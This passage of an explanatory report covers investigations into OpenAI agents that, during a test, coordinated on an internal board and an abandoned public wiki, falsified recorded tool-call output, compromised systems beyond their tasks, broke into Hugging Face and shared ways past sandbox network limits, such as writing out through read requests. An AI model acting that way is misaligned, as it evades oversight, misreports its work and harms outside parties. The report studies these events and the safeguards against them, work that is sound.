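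Monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded output of tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied (about 7%). All the cases they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements seem to conflict, unless they refer to different logs or runs.

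### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required several unusual conditions. One was that some tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could work for longer.

The benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve through the specified flaw. This is more than the share that no model had solved, perhaps because models had solved some of them another way.

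The agents looked for help partly because their tasks were impossible, but impossible tasks are not rare outside such tests. A payment agent might have to confirm an invoice with a supplier that has closed, or open an attachment that nobody uploaded. The first message on the May board came from an agent that was only missing a file.

OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers normally get, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Afterwards, it tested some of these safeguards:

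- With the instructions and software that customers use for coding, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its previous level.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In normal use, it either blocks such an action or asks the user to confirm it.

These results are preliminary and come from the company whose models caused the incident, but they suggest that ordinary customers faced a much smaller risk than the test environment did. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, 700 would have become at most seven. Seven agents would find less than 700 would, but one of them could still post a credential for the others. The tests do not establish how the safeguards would perform against agents that had learned to evade them.

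OpenAI concludes that organisations "should no longer assume" that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or proceed in a straight line, or expect "the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers" to hold such attacks back. It recommends several independent controls for each security goal. The package server had been a single point of failure for two goals, because it connected the agents with one another and gave them a way to the internet.

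### Limits of the two reports

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they studied, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The May board and the events of 19 July were outside their scope, so OpenAI is the only source for both. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. It withheld some figures and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about the text.

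The first transcripts that OpenAI selected covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but the researchers later had a larger, fairly complete set. With it, they could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages.

Wijk and colleagues could not feasibly read all this material by hand, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes noticed only later, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The researchers also could not rule out that their agents had lied. The main sequence of events is more reliable than the classifications of motives, such as the 97 and 21 out of 100, because both reports agree on the sequence and Hugging Face had detected the break-in independently.

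### Posts on a public wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers. The agents shared answers to timed research questions and ways around their sandbox limits. On 20 June, one agent posted a method for getting past a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another claimed that the method had worked.

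Here the agents did not need a shared internal server. Von Arx and colleagues infer that the agents had permission to read the internet but not to write to it, and that they found a way to write using read requests, which is possible because a request for a web page also sends text to the website. The agents also adapted to the site's administrator. When one noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup with a name beginning with "ZZZ".

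The posts and their dates are public, but Von Arx and colleagues had no access to the agents' reasoning and call their account of the causes a best guess. They do not know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They believe that OpenAI discovered the board and intervened, because visits from addresses linked to the company began on 21 June and the agents' posts stopped abruptly a day later, apart from a few in early July. If so, some people at OpenAI had seen agents cooperating on an outside website days before on-call staff, who may have been different people, let the ExploitGym run continue.

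OpenAI has confirmed part of this account. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company said its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards. A spokesperson told Reuters the activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. Von Arx and colleagues had also concluded that the two groups of agents were probably separate.

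The number of agents on the wiki is unknown. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 different names, but an agent can use several names or share one with other agents. Wijk and colleagues could match names to transcripts, which outside researchers cannot do.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had found more websites with activity by agents that OpenAI seemed to have built. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported at least 14 sites with likely agent activity. Most had only a few posts, and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. At that time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

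One confirmed case refutes the claim that separate sandboxes always keep agents apart, but estimating how often sandboxes fail also requires the number of runs in which agents stayed isolated. Companies do not publish that number, and researchers find only groups that leave visible traces. The figure of 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands is not a general rate, because it comes from one set of tests with many impossible tasks and reduced safeguards. A company that relies on isolation would have to test its own system, for example by planting a harmless note in one sandbox and checking whether agents in the others can find it.
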